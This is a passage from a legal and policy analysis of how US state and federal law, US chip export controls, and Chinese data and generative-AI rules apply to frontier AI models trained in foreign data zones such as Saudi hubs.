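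The word "developed" is harder to apply when a team in Manhattan designs a model, writes the training code and monitors a run in Riyadh. The computation takes place in Saudi Arabia, but people usually say software is developed where the programmers are. On that reading, the RAISE Act would cover a run in a foreign data zone from its first day, even if the model were never released. A company could respond that the model doesn't exist until the computation produces its parameters.

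The amended act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Unlike earlier drafts, it contains no audit requirement or whistleblower protection. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the New York Department of Financial Services can make and enforce rules. The department could therefore define "developed" by regulation, while in California judges will decide the open questions about reach.

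Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor to check their compliance. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits start a year later. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

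The audit could give Illinois information about a data zone that its own officials cannot inspect. The state can require a company doing business in Chicago to hire an auditor and give that auditor access. For a data zone in Riyadh, the developer would then need the Saudi operator's consent, which it could get in the hosting contract.

Applying its law to foreign training runs is harder for Illinois than for California, because frontier developers tend to have their headquarters outside Illinois. Illinois courts also presume that the state's statutes don't apply beyond its borders. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court limited the state's consumer fraud law to transactions that take place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. If courts applied the same test to the new act, the attorney general's case against a San Francisco company that wrote its framework in California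 and trained its model in Riyadh would have to rely on the company's Illinois customers.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are in effect a national standard, since developers will deploy their advanced models in those states and across the country. This is convincing for any developer that sells in the United States, wherever it trains, but the argument does not apply to a Gulf developer that does not sell there.

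### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. There was still no comprehensive federal AI statute in early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

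President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that a president cannot eliminate state laws. He is right that an order alone repeals nothing. The task force would have to persuade a court that a state law breaches the Constitution or a federal statute, and the Commerce Clause argument against SB 53 is weaker since *Ross*. The Justice Department did sue over Colorado's broader AI law, but the state replaced that law in May 2026 before any court ruled. A new Super Intelligence Task Force has since taken over the first task force's staff and open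 cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

Political pressure has achieved more. Utah's HB 286, which had the same 10^26 threshold, died in the state senate after the White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Federal proposals to limit state AI laws have become milder. In March 2026 the White House published a framework under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). A House discussion draft in June would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI systems. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing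 "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the areas that make up most of SB 53. The word "new" makes it unclear whether laws already in force would survive.

That text may already be out of date. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text is not yet out. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. If her version passed, a San Francisco company training in Riyadh could have to comply with both federal and California rules for the same run.

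A hub agreement with Saudi Arabia could also displace state law without any AI statute. California once required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four because it interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments, even though those agreements did not expressly override state law. SB 53 likewise requires companies to disclose facts about what they do abroad. The conflict would be milder than in *Garamendi* because developers may redact whatever would endanger US national security, but a company that had promised its Saudi hosts confidentiality could still cite the case.

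## US federal law: rules that follow American companies and American chips

For about a year, the federal government required developers of the largest AI models to report on their training runs. President Trump revoked the requirement in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it. The federal government's remaining power over a training run in a Saudi data zone comes mostly from the chips, which stay under US export control after they arrive.

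### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, general models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights against theft, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm. Until the department wrote a technical definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

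The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president survey industries important to national defence. Critics argued that Congress had meant the act to allow occasional studies of supply, not a permanent reporting system for software companies.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports routine. It would have applied to every "covered U.S. person", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, people located in the United States, and companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. Each would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. BIS would then have sent it questions to answer within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

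The proposal applied regardless of where the run took place, so a San Francisco company would have had to report a run in Riyadh just as it would one in Texas. Opening a Riyadh branch would have made no difference, because a branch is legally part of the company. A Saudi subsidiary is a separate company organised under Saudi law, so the definition did not cover it. BIS could still have pursued the parent by arguing that the parent's engineers were conducting the run, much as California could argue under SB 53 that a parent "initiated" it.

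Without the six-month horizon, a company could have started and finished a training run between two quarterly reports without reporting it. At the speed assumed earlier, Humain's first 18,000 chips pass 10^26 operations in 64 days. The proposal also covered anyone acquiring a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second. Humain's first phase, at 4.5 × 10^19, would fall below that threshold even if an American company owned it.

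Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalized the rule. The Biden administration also never finalized a January 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of those customers' large training runs.

### What developers owe the federal government now

As of early December 2026, no federal statute or order required developers to report training runs. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The review is voluntary, and the government gets no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The administration has since completed the framework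 for these reviews, according to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed strengthening the order and criticized decisions that rest on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Even a compulsory review would do little about a training run in a foreign data zone, because it begins when a company prepares to release a model.

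The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, contains more about training. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page accord under which the companies adopt internal controls to monitor models "during training and deployment", set up an internal team to check those controls, and use outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the target dates the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day.

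A signatory that monitored its models in Texas but exempted a training run in Riyadh would struggle to justify the difference, but it would break no law. The accord has no statutory force and carries no penalty, and developers that did not sign it, such as Humain, have promised nothing. It could still matter in court, because, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out, voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, including for companies that never made them. After an accident, a judge hearing a negligence claim might ask why a developer did less than its competitors had promised.

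Executive Order 14434, signed on the day of the accord, replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language but puts no duties on private companies, according to the same law firm. The order called for a draft statutory definition by late November, which could change which technologies existing laws cover, but only if Congress adopts it. A Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate policy across agencies, has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities.

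Two bills would create real duties. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, and its effect on state laws is still in dispute. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rewritten version would widen incident reporting and require disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems whose training used over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, and that an operator offering the system to others would be covered only if it had earned at least $500 million from it the year before. Cheap Saudi electricity would not help a developer stay below the $100 million threshold, because the bill uses US prices wherever the run takes place. Humain's 18,000 chips would take 64 days, or 27.6 million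 chip-hours, to reach 10^26 operations, so that run would cost more than $100 million at any US price above about $3.60 per chip-hour.

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain.

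### How American law follows a chip

Export control works on goods rather than companies. If an item is subject to the Export Administration Regulations, the American rulebook on exports, anyone who holds it has to follow them, whatever their nationality. Goods made in the United States stay subject to the regulations wherever they go. Most Nvidia chips come from factories in Taiwan, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule. For a Blackwell chip on its way to Riyadh, the reasoning runs as follows:

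1. **Production.** The factory in Taiwan makes the chip with equipment and software that derive from American technology on BIS's lists.
2. **Performance.** The chip is powerful enough to count as an advanced computing item. BIS measures this by total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A Blackwell chip that does 2,500 trillion operations a second at 16 bits has a TPP of 40,000. The main control starts at 4,800.
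3. **Destination.** For advanced chips, the foreign direct product rule applies to every country in the world.
4. **Result.** The chip is subject to American regulations as though someone had made it in Texas, and it needs a licence if its destination, recipient or use is on a restricted list.

Unlike the European Commission's count of operations, TPP stays roughly the same when a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

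Saudi Arabia is in country group D:4, a list originally about missile technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that sending advanced chips to any country in that group requires a licence. The requirement applies whoever the user is, so an American developer installing its own chips in a Riyadh hub would need permission from the US government.

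US export controls still apply after the chips are delivered. A Saudi buyer needs US permission to send them on to Jordan, which the regulations call a reexport, and may need it to pass them to another firm in Riyadh, which they call a transfer (in-country). These rules apply whatever law governs the data zone. Even if Saudi Arabia agreed that French law governed a hub, a French operator there would still need an American licence for its chips.

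Using Chinese chips may not avoid the control. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere in the world risked breaking American rules, because the chips had probably been made with American software or equipment without a licence. On that view, the foreign direct product rule could cover even a hub filled with Huawei hardware. The rule would be harder to enforce there, since no American supplier could threaten to stop deliveries.

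### The AI Diffusion Rule and its control on weights

BIS tried to extend this system to almost the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Companies would generally have had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits, countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none, and most others had national allowances. Saudi Arabia and the UAE each had an allowance of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, although companies could apply for separate authorisation for particular data centres. Humain's first 18,000 chips have a combined TPP of 720 million, which would have used about nine-tenths of the Saudi allowance.

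The Diffusion Rule also created an export-control category for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It excluded models weaker than the best model with published weights. Companies from the United States and its close allies could use exceptions for many transfers.

For data zones, the most far-reaching part was a new foreign direct product rule for weights, under which a model trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls could become subject to those controls itself. No other rule considered here would have tied a model so directly to the chips it was trained on. A Saudi developer that trained a large closed model in Riyadh on Nvidia chips, for example, might have needed a US licence to send its own weights to a customer in another country.

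The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rescission removed both the weights category and the accompanying foreign direct product rule. General restrictions still apply when an American company sends weights to an embargoed country or a weapons programme, but BIS no longer has a control specific to frontier-model weights.

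### Renting chips in a third country

Until November 2026 it was unclear whether American rules stopped a Chinese company from renting chips that it could not buy. From 17 November 2023, a BIS rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), required exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country (BIS's group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran). But BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Southeast Asian countries became leading importers of advanced chips, and data centres there rented them to Chinese customers.

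BIS narrowed this opening in May 2025 with guidance on training AI models for companies headquartered in China and the other group D:5 countries. A cloud company helping such a customer train a model might need a licence if it knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applied to the exporter who supplied the chips and to US persons who supported the training.

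The limit on US persons depends on nationality, not on where the goods come from. An American network engineer at a Saudi data centre could need a licence to help with such a run, even if her employer had no other connection with the United States. The definition of a US person covers foreign branches of American companies but not their foreign subsidiaries. The limit applies only when the person knows of the weapons or intelligence use, so the guidance hardly affected a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial chatbot.

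*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the BIS rule that ended Moonshot's plans in Indonesia, drops the condition that the model have a military use. In force since 19 November 2026, it requires a licence to supply advanced chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a group D:5 country. BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts systems used only to rank or recommend products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

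The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It equals 300 Blackwell chips, a sixtieth of the number in Humain's first cluster. At 40 per cent utilisation, 300 Blackwell chips would take about four days to perform 10^23 operations, more than a year to perform 10^25 and over ten years to perform 10^26. A Chinese company that stayed just under the limit could train a small language model but not, realistically, a frontier model.

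The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one, so a customer could rent 250 chips at each of ten unconnected sites without passing it. But that would be no use for one large training run, which needs its chips close together.

The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. If a Saudi operator lawfully bought 18,000 chips for local customers and then rented 1,000 of them to a Beijing developer in 2027, it would need a licence, because BIS regards the change of use as a transfer within the country even if no chip moves. Operators that were already serving customers like the Beijing developer have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. Data centres run by American companies have no exemption, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

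A Beijing group that rented chips through a new Saudi subsidiary would count as a Saudi customer under the draft hub law. American export law would still treat the customer as Chinese, because BIS considers the ultimate parent.

Hub operators will also have to disclose who their customers are. If a data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows a restricted customer is involved. A guest country's secrecy law would not excuse the operator, and the supplier would have to refuse the sale or apply for a licence. The Saudi draft probably allows this disclosure in a virtual hub, because a provider's own list of customers isn't customer content.

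### Whether BIS has the power to regulate rentals

The legal basis of the remote-access rule is weaker than that of a control on shipments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports of commodities, software and technology, and a Saudi company renting out time on its own machines exports none of these in the ordinary sense. WilmerHale sees a "lack of clarity" about whether the statute authorises all of the rule, and notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have expressly granted this power. That support suggests BIS doubted it already had the power, although an agency may reasonably ask Congress to confirm an authority it thinks it has.

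BIS can reply that it is regulating the chip, that it permitted the export only for a particular user and use, and that a new use requires new permission. This argument is strongest where one customer takes over most of a data centre, since that comes close to handing over the chips. It is weaker for a customer renting 301 chips out of 18,000. A company challenging BIS in court would probably have to argue that the agency had acted wholly outside its powers, because the 2018 act exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies.

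BIS also maintains that some past rentals were already unlawful. According to WilmerHale, BIS reads the 2023 rule as covering data centres where a company from a restricted country uses more than half of the computing power, and says that companies in breach should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. Companies that relied on the published advice about cloud services have a good argument that they lacked fair notice.

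The threat of losing American supplies may be enough to secure compliance without a court ruling. BIS can put a company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send it almost anything subject to American export controls. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, and six other Southeast Asian companies.

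### Licences for Gulf buyers

The largest Gulf projects have obtained chips through agreements with Washington. Wilkins's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* gives the numbers for Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, and EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) explains the more generous terms that the UAE received in July 2026.

| Date | Recipient | What the US government allowed |
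|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 advanced chips |
| November 2025 | G42, UAE | Up to 35,000 advanced chips |
| July 2026 | G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Purchases without a licence until 6 April 2027 |
| July 2026 | Eight US companies building in the UAE, including Microsoft and OpenAI | Purchases without a licence |
| November 2026 | Qatar | 300,000 chips, up to 200,000 of them for data centres owned by American companies and the rest for the state-owned company QAI |

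If all 35,000 of Humain's chips were Blackwells working on one run at 40 per cent utilisation, they would pass 10^26 operations in about 33 days. Their combined TPP would be 1.4 billion, nearly twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed all of Saudi Arabia without special authorisation.

The Commerce Department made the 2025 approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements but did not publish the terms, and American law generally keeps licence files confidential. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers sales of certain chips to China, gives some idea of what BIS asks for. It requires buyers to screen their customers "rigorously" enough to prevent unauthorised remote access. It also limits shipments to half the volume sold for use in the United States, so that American buyers do not go short.

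In October 2026, Humain agreed to buy about 27,000 more Nvidia chips, subject to American approval, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Of the 84 megawatts of new capacity, 50 are for an unnamed American customer. If the chips are divided in the same proportion, that customer would get about 16,000, nearly as many as in Humain's first cluster. An American company could then train a frontier model in Saudi Arabia under an American chip licence, with no federal duty to disclose the run.

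The UAE's terms are better because BIS changed its export control status. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) reports that the UAE left groups D:3 and D:4 and joined A:5, a group of close American partners. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) lists BIS's reasons, including that the UAE is a major defence partner and has committed to protecting American technology. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) objects that it is unclear what the United States got in return.

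After the November rule, most other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, though BIS will presume approval, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* (2026) notes that the end-use and end-user controls still apply to companies on the approved list, so G42 would need a licence to rent a large cluster to a Beijing developer.

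G42 and Core42 keep their access to chips if they become US companies by the 6 April 2027 deadline. Otherwise they have to ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The rule does not explain what becoming a US company involves. June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, thinks it could mean moving headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing shareholders, and expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the present arrangement. If G42 did reincorporate in Delaware, it would become a US person. The limits on US persons described above would then apply to it even for work done in Abu Dhabi, but it would still not have to report on its models to the US government.

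### Bills on remote access and chip location

Congress could settle the dispute over BIS's authority. The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by mid-November 2026, but other proposals were under discussion for the annual defence bill, which usually passes in December. Lau and colleagues report that a revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. House leaders of both parties supported adding some chip restrictions, but the wording was still changing on 1 December.

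Under the remote-access rule, BIS can license Chinese customers of a Gulf data centre case by case. A permanent ban would remove that discretion, at least for the newest chips. A Gulf operator that wanted to serve both American and Chinese developers would then have to offer the Chinese developers older hardware or none.

The Chip Security Act, another candidate for the defence bill, deals with smuggling. As introduced, it would require advanced chips to have some way to confirm their location after export. Nvidia has meanwhile announced that some overseas cloud providers must verify the location of its chips. A location check could show that chips licensed for Riyadh are still there, which would have helped with the rack that turned up in Shanghai. It would not show who is using the chips or for what. Whether American officials could enter a hub to find out depends on the terms of entry.

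### What chip controls can and cannot do about a training run

Export controls govern who may use advanced computing power and for what general purpose. They don't require anyone to test a model, write a safety plan or report an accident. Suppose a Canadian developer rents 10,000 chips from Humain and trains a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in power grids. Humain's licence might require it to check the customer's ownership and secure the building. If the developer is headquartered in Toronto and has a Canadian parent, the remote-access rules are satisfied, and they don't require anyone to examine what the model can do. But a Chinese company that wanted to use 400 Blackwell chips in the same building to forecast crop yields would need a licence, even if its model posed no danger.

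BIS would answer that its rules are meant to keep dangerous technology from rivals, and that a company's headquarters is a reasonable guide to that risk. Its November rule refers to weapons, espionage and disinformation. Frontier-safety laws address a different danger, that a developer from a friendly country builds something it cannot control, and the location of its headquarters does not help predict that.

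Security conditions may still have some safety benefit, because a licence that requires a data centre to control entry and keep out unauthorised users also makes theft of a model's weights less likely. BIS could probably attach stricter conditions, and some proposals would use licences to impose safety duties directly on developers. At present, either step would depend on officials choosing to require it, in documents the public seldom sees.

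The control also depends on buyers wanting more chips. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell for training, and that chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. A Gulf operator planning its next cluster therefore has a strong reason to follow BIS's rules on its current one. An operator that already had enough hardware, or had a good Chinese alternative, could rent its chips to anyone and accept the loss of future supplies.

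## Serving the public or affecting the country: Chinese and South Korean rules

American export rules apply to a Beijing developer even when it rents a server hall in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. China's main rules on generative AI do not follow the developer abroad, because they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. South Korea's rules are broader and apply to conduct anywhere that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Neither the Chinese nor the South Korean rules depend on which law governs a data zone.

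### Whom the Chinese measures cover

China regulates chatbots and image generators mainly through the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for generative AI services, 2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the measures jointly with six other government bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023.

Under Article 2, the measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to companies, universities or research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering the public such a service. A Beijing company could therefore train a frontier model in Riyadh and sell it only in the Gulf without being subject to the measures, while a Saudi company that opened its chatbot to users in Shanghai would be covered.

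The April 2023 draft mentioned development as well as use, as the law firm Han Kun shows in its comparison of the two texts, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023). Like the final text, it was limited to services for the public in China, so how much pure research it would have covered is debatable. Three of the firm's lawyers, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), thought in *平衡与发展* that the final text greatly reduced the compliance burden on developers. It also reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI for internal work.

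The word "public" creates some hard cases. Suppose a Riyadh developer sells a Shanghai bank API access to its model. If only the bank's staff use the model, to summarise loan files, neither company is serving the public. If the bank lets its customers use the model through a chat window, the bank is serving the public, and the developer probably is too, because Article 22 counts companies that provide generative AI through an API as providers.

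### From a public launch back to the training run

Article 7 requires developers that launch a model in China to have used data and foundation models from lawful sources in training it, respected intellectual property, and had consent or another legal basis for using personal information. The article has no geographic limit, so a Beijing developer that trains a model in Malaysia and launches it at home a year later has to meet these requirements for a run that the measures did not cover at the time. The AI Act's copyright duty causes the same difficulty for a developer that decides to sell in Europe only after training.

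*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, describes procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. The American research centre CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing intensely and releasing models quickly.

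During an inspection under Article 19, a provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithm works. It must also give officials the technical and data support they need. Officials could probably use this duty to ask about a foreign cluster, although the article doesn't mention chips or their location.

### What a filing contains

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, this in practice includes almost every chatbot or image generator open to the public. ChinaTalk describes the older algorithm registration as largely a formality, whereas under the newer filing for large models the authorities test the model themselves, often more than once.

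The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the model filing as follows:

1. The company contacts the internet regulator of its home province and gets the filing form.
2. It assesses its own model and prepares the documents and test accounts.
3. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and tests the model's safety.
If the model fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
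4. If the model passes, the national regulator reviews the documents and tests the model again, and issues a filing number if it is satisfied. A company that fails at this stage has to redo the filing.

The documents include a safety assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Companies also provide two test accounts, one with the extra content filters on and one with them off, which lets officials see what the model does without them. A company that only builds on a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler registration and doesn't have to submit the safety report.

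Guangzhou's list covers training data and the workings of the algorithm, but not where the company trained the model. Peking University's internal form, *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), requires staff who develop a model to state the number and manufacturer of the training chips, whether they used an outside cloud company, and where the servers are, including the country if they are abroad. The university may have copied these questions from the regulator's form, but the university's form is not evidence that the regulator requires the same answers.

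A filing that disclosed offshore training would not necessarily fail. The Interim Measures do not make offshore training a ground for refusal, and Article 6 encourages but does not require the use of "secure and trustworthy" chips and computing resources.

Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025) reports that companies had completed filings for more than 700 generative AI products by December 2025. Foreign-owned companies can file too. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reports the approval of a voice assistant from Mercedes-Benz's sales company in China. But the applicant was a Chinese company and the assistant relies on a model from Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese business, so the approval is not a precedent for a model trained by a foreign developer. A Riyadh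 developer with no Chinese subsidiary has no home province, so it is not obvious which office it would apply to.

### Blocking a service from abroad

When a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 has the CAC notify "relevant bodies" to take technical and other measures. In practice that would usually mean having network operators block the service. Blocking requires no access to the company's bank accounts or staff, so China avoids the problem European regulators had with Clearview AI. Blocking doesn't affect the training run, though, and the developer keeps its model and its other customers.

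Under Article 21, companies within reach of Chinese officials also face the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and personal information laws. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn the provider, order it to correct the problem and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service.

### Chinese developers in South-East Asia

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data into Malaysian data centres and trained models there on American chips. *Beyond the Matrix*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, retells the story and says the engineers "smuggled" the drives, which suggests a crime. But American rules did not clearly forbid renting the chips this way at the time, and whether the engineers broke Chinese law depends on what was on the drives.

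The Financial Times reported on 27 November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asia, citing two people with direct knowledge of the matter. The Irish Times republished the report as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), and Reuters' *China's tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* repeated the account, citing the Financial Times. The companies reportedly leased space from non-Chinese owners and had increased their training abroad since April 2025, when Washington moved to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

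The evidence is therefore press reporting, partly from unnamed people, and neither company had publicly confirmed it in these accounts. It fits with Moonshot's abandoned Indonesian deal, which was of the same type, although that account also relied on unnamed sources. Industry experts also told Asia Times in 2026 that Chinese companies could easily rent computing power in the region or install their own servers there, then deploy the finished model in China. Since November 2026, a rental large enough for a frontier model has needed an American licence.

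If the reports are right, Alibaba and ByteDance did not violate the Interim Measures by training in Malaysia or elsewhere in the region. The measures would apply once they offered the new models to the Chinese public. The Chinese government seems more concerned with whose chips its companies use than where they train their models. Asia Times reports that after the US government said in December 2025 it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, Chinese authorities asked large technology companies to consider Chinese chips first.

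### Data leaving China

The Chinese rules that affect an offshore run most directly concern data. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 and rules that the CAC relaxed in March 2024, a company's obligations depend on what it sends abroad:

| Data sent abroad since 1 January of the year | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| "Important data", meaning data whose misuse could harm national security, the economy or public safety | A CAC security assessment |
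| Personal information on more than 1 million people, or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000 | The same |
| Personal information on 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract with the recipient, or certification |
| Personal information on fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None of these |

Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power or telecoms companies, need an assessment for any personal information or important data they send abroad. Some everyday purposes, such as booking a hotel, are exempt, but training AI models is not.

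Data counts as exported whether it leaves China on hard drives or stays in Hangzhou while a cluster in Riyadh reads it over the network. If Saudi Arabia designated China for its virtual hubs, Chinese law would govern a Chinese customer's content there, but sending data to the hub would still be an export because the hub is outside China.

These limits affect the stages of training differently. The first and largest stage, pre-training, uses mostly public web text, much of which a developer can download to servers abroad without exporting anything from China. Fine-tuning on the conversations of millions of Chinese users is much harder offshore, because exporting those conversations would need a security assessment. A developer can avoid the assessment by pre-training in Malaysia, copying the weights to China and fine-tuning there.

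Carmakers have a harder time moving training data abroad. The Beijing municipal government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024) lists the data that companies in Beijing's free-trade zone may export only under these procedures. The data it classes as important includes video filmed from cars that shows faces, number plates or road signs, and data on traffic flows around military sites. A company in the zone would need an assessment before it could train a self-driving model in a Saudi hub on footage from Beijing streets.

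The Personal Information Protection Law also covers companies outside China that process information about people in China in order to sell them something or analyse their behaviour. It would apply if a Riyadh developer trained a model on the chats of its users in China to improve the service it sells them. Other Chinese rules limit handing data to foreign courts and regulators.

### Technology exports and the Cybersecurity Law

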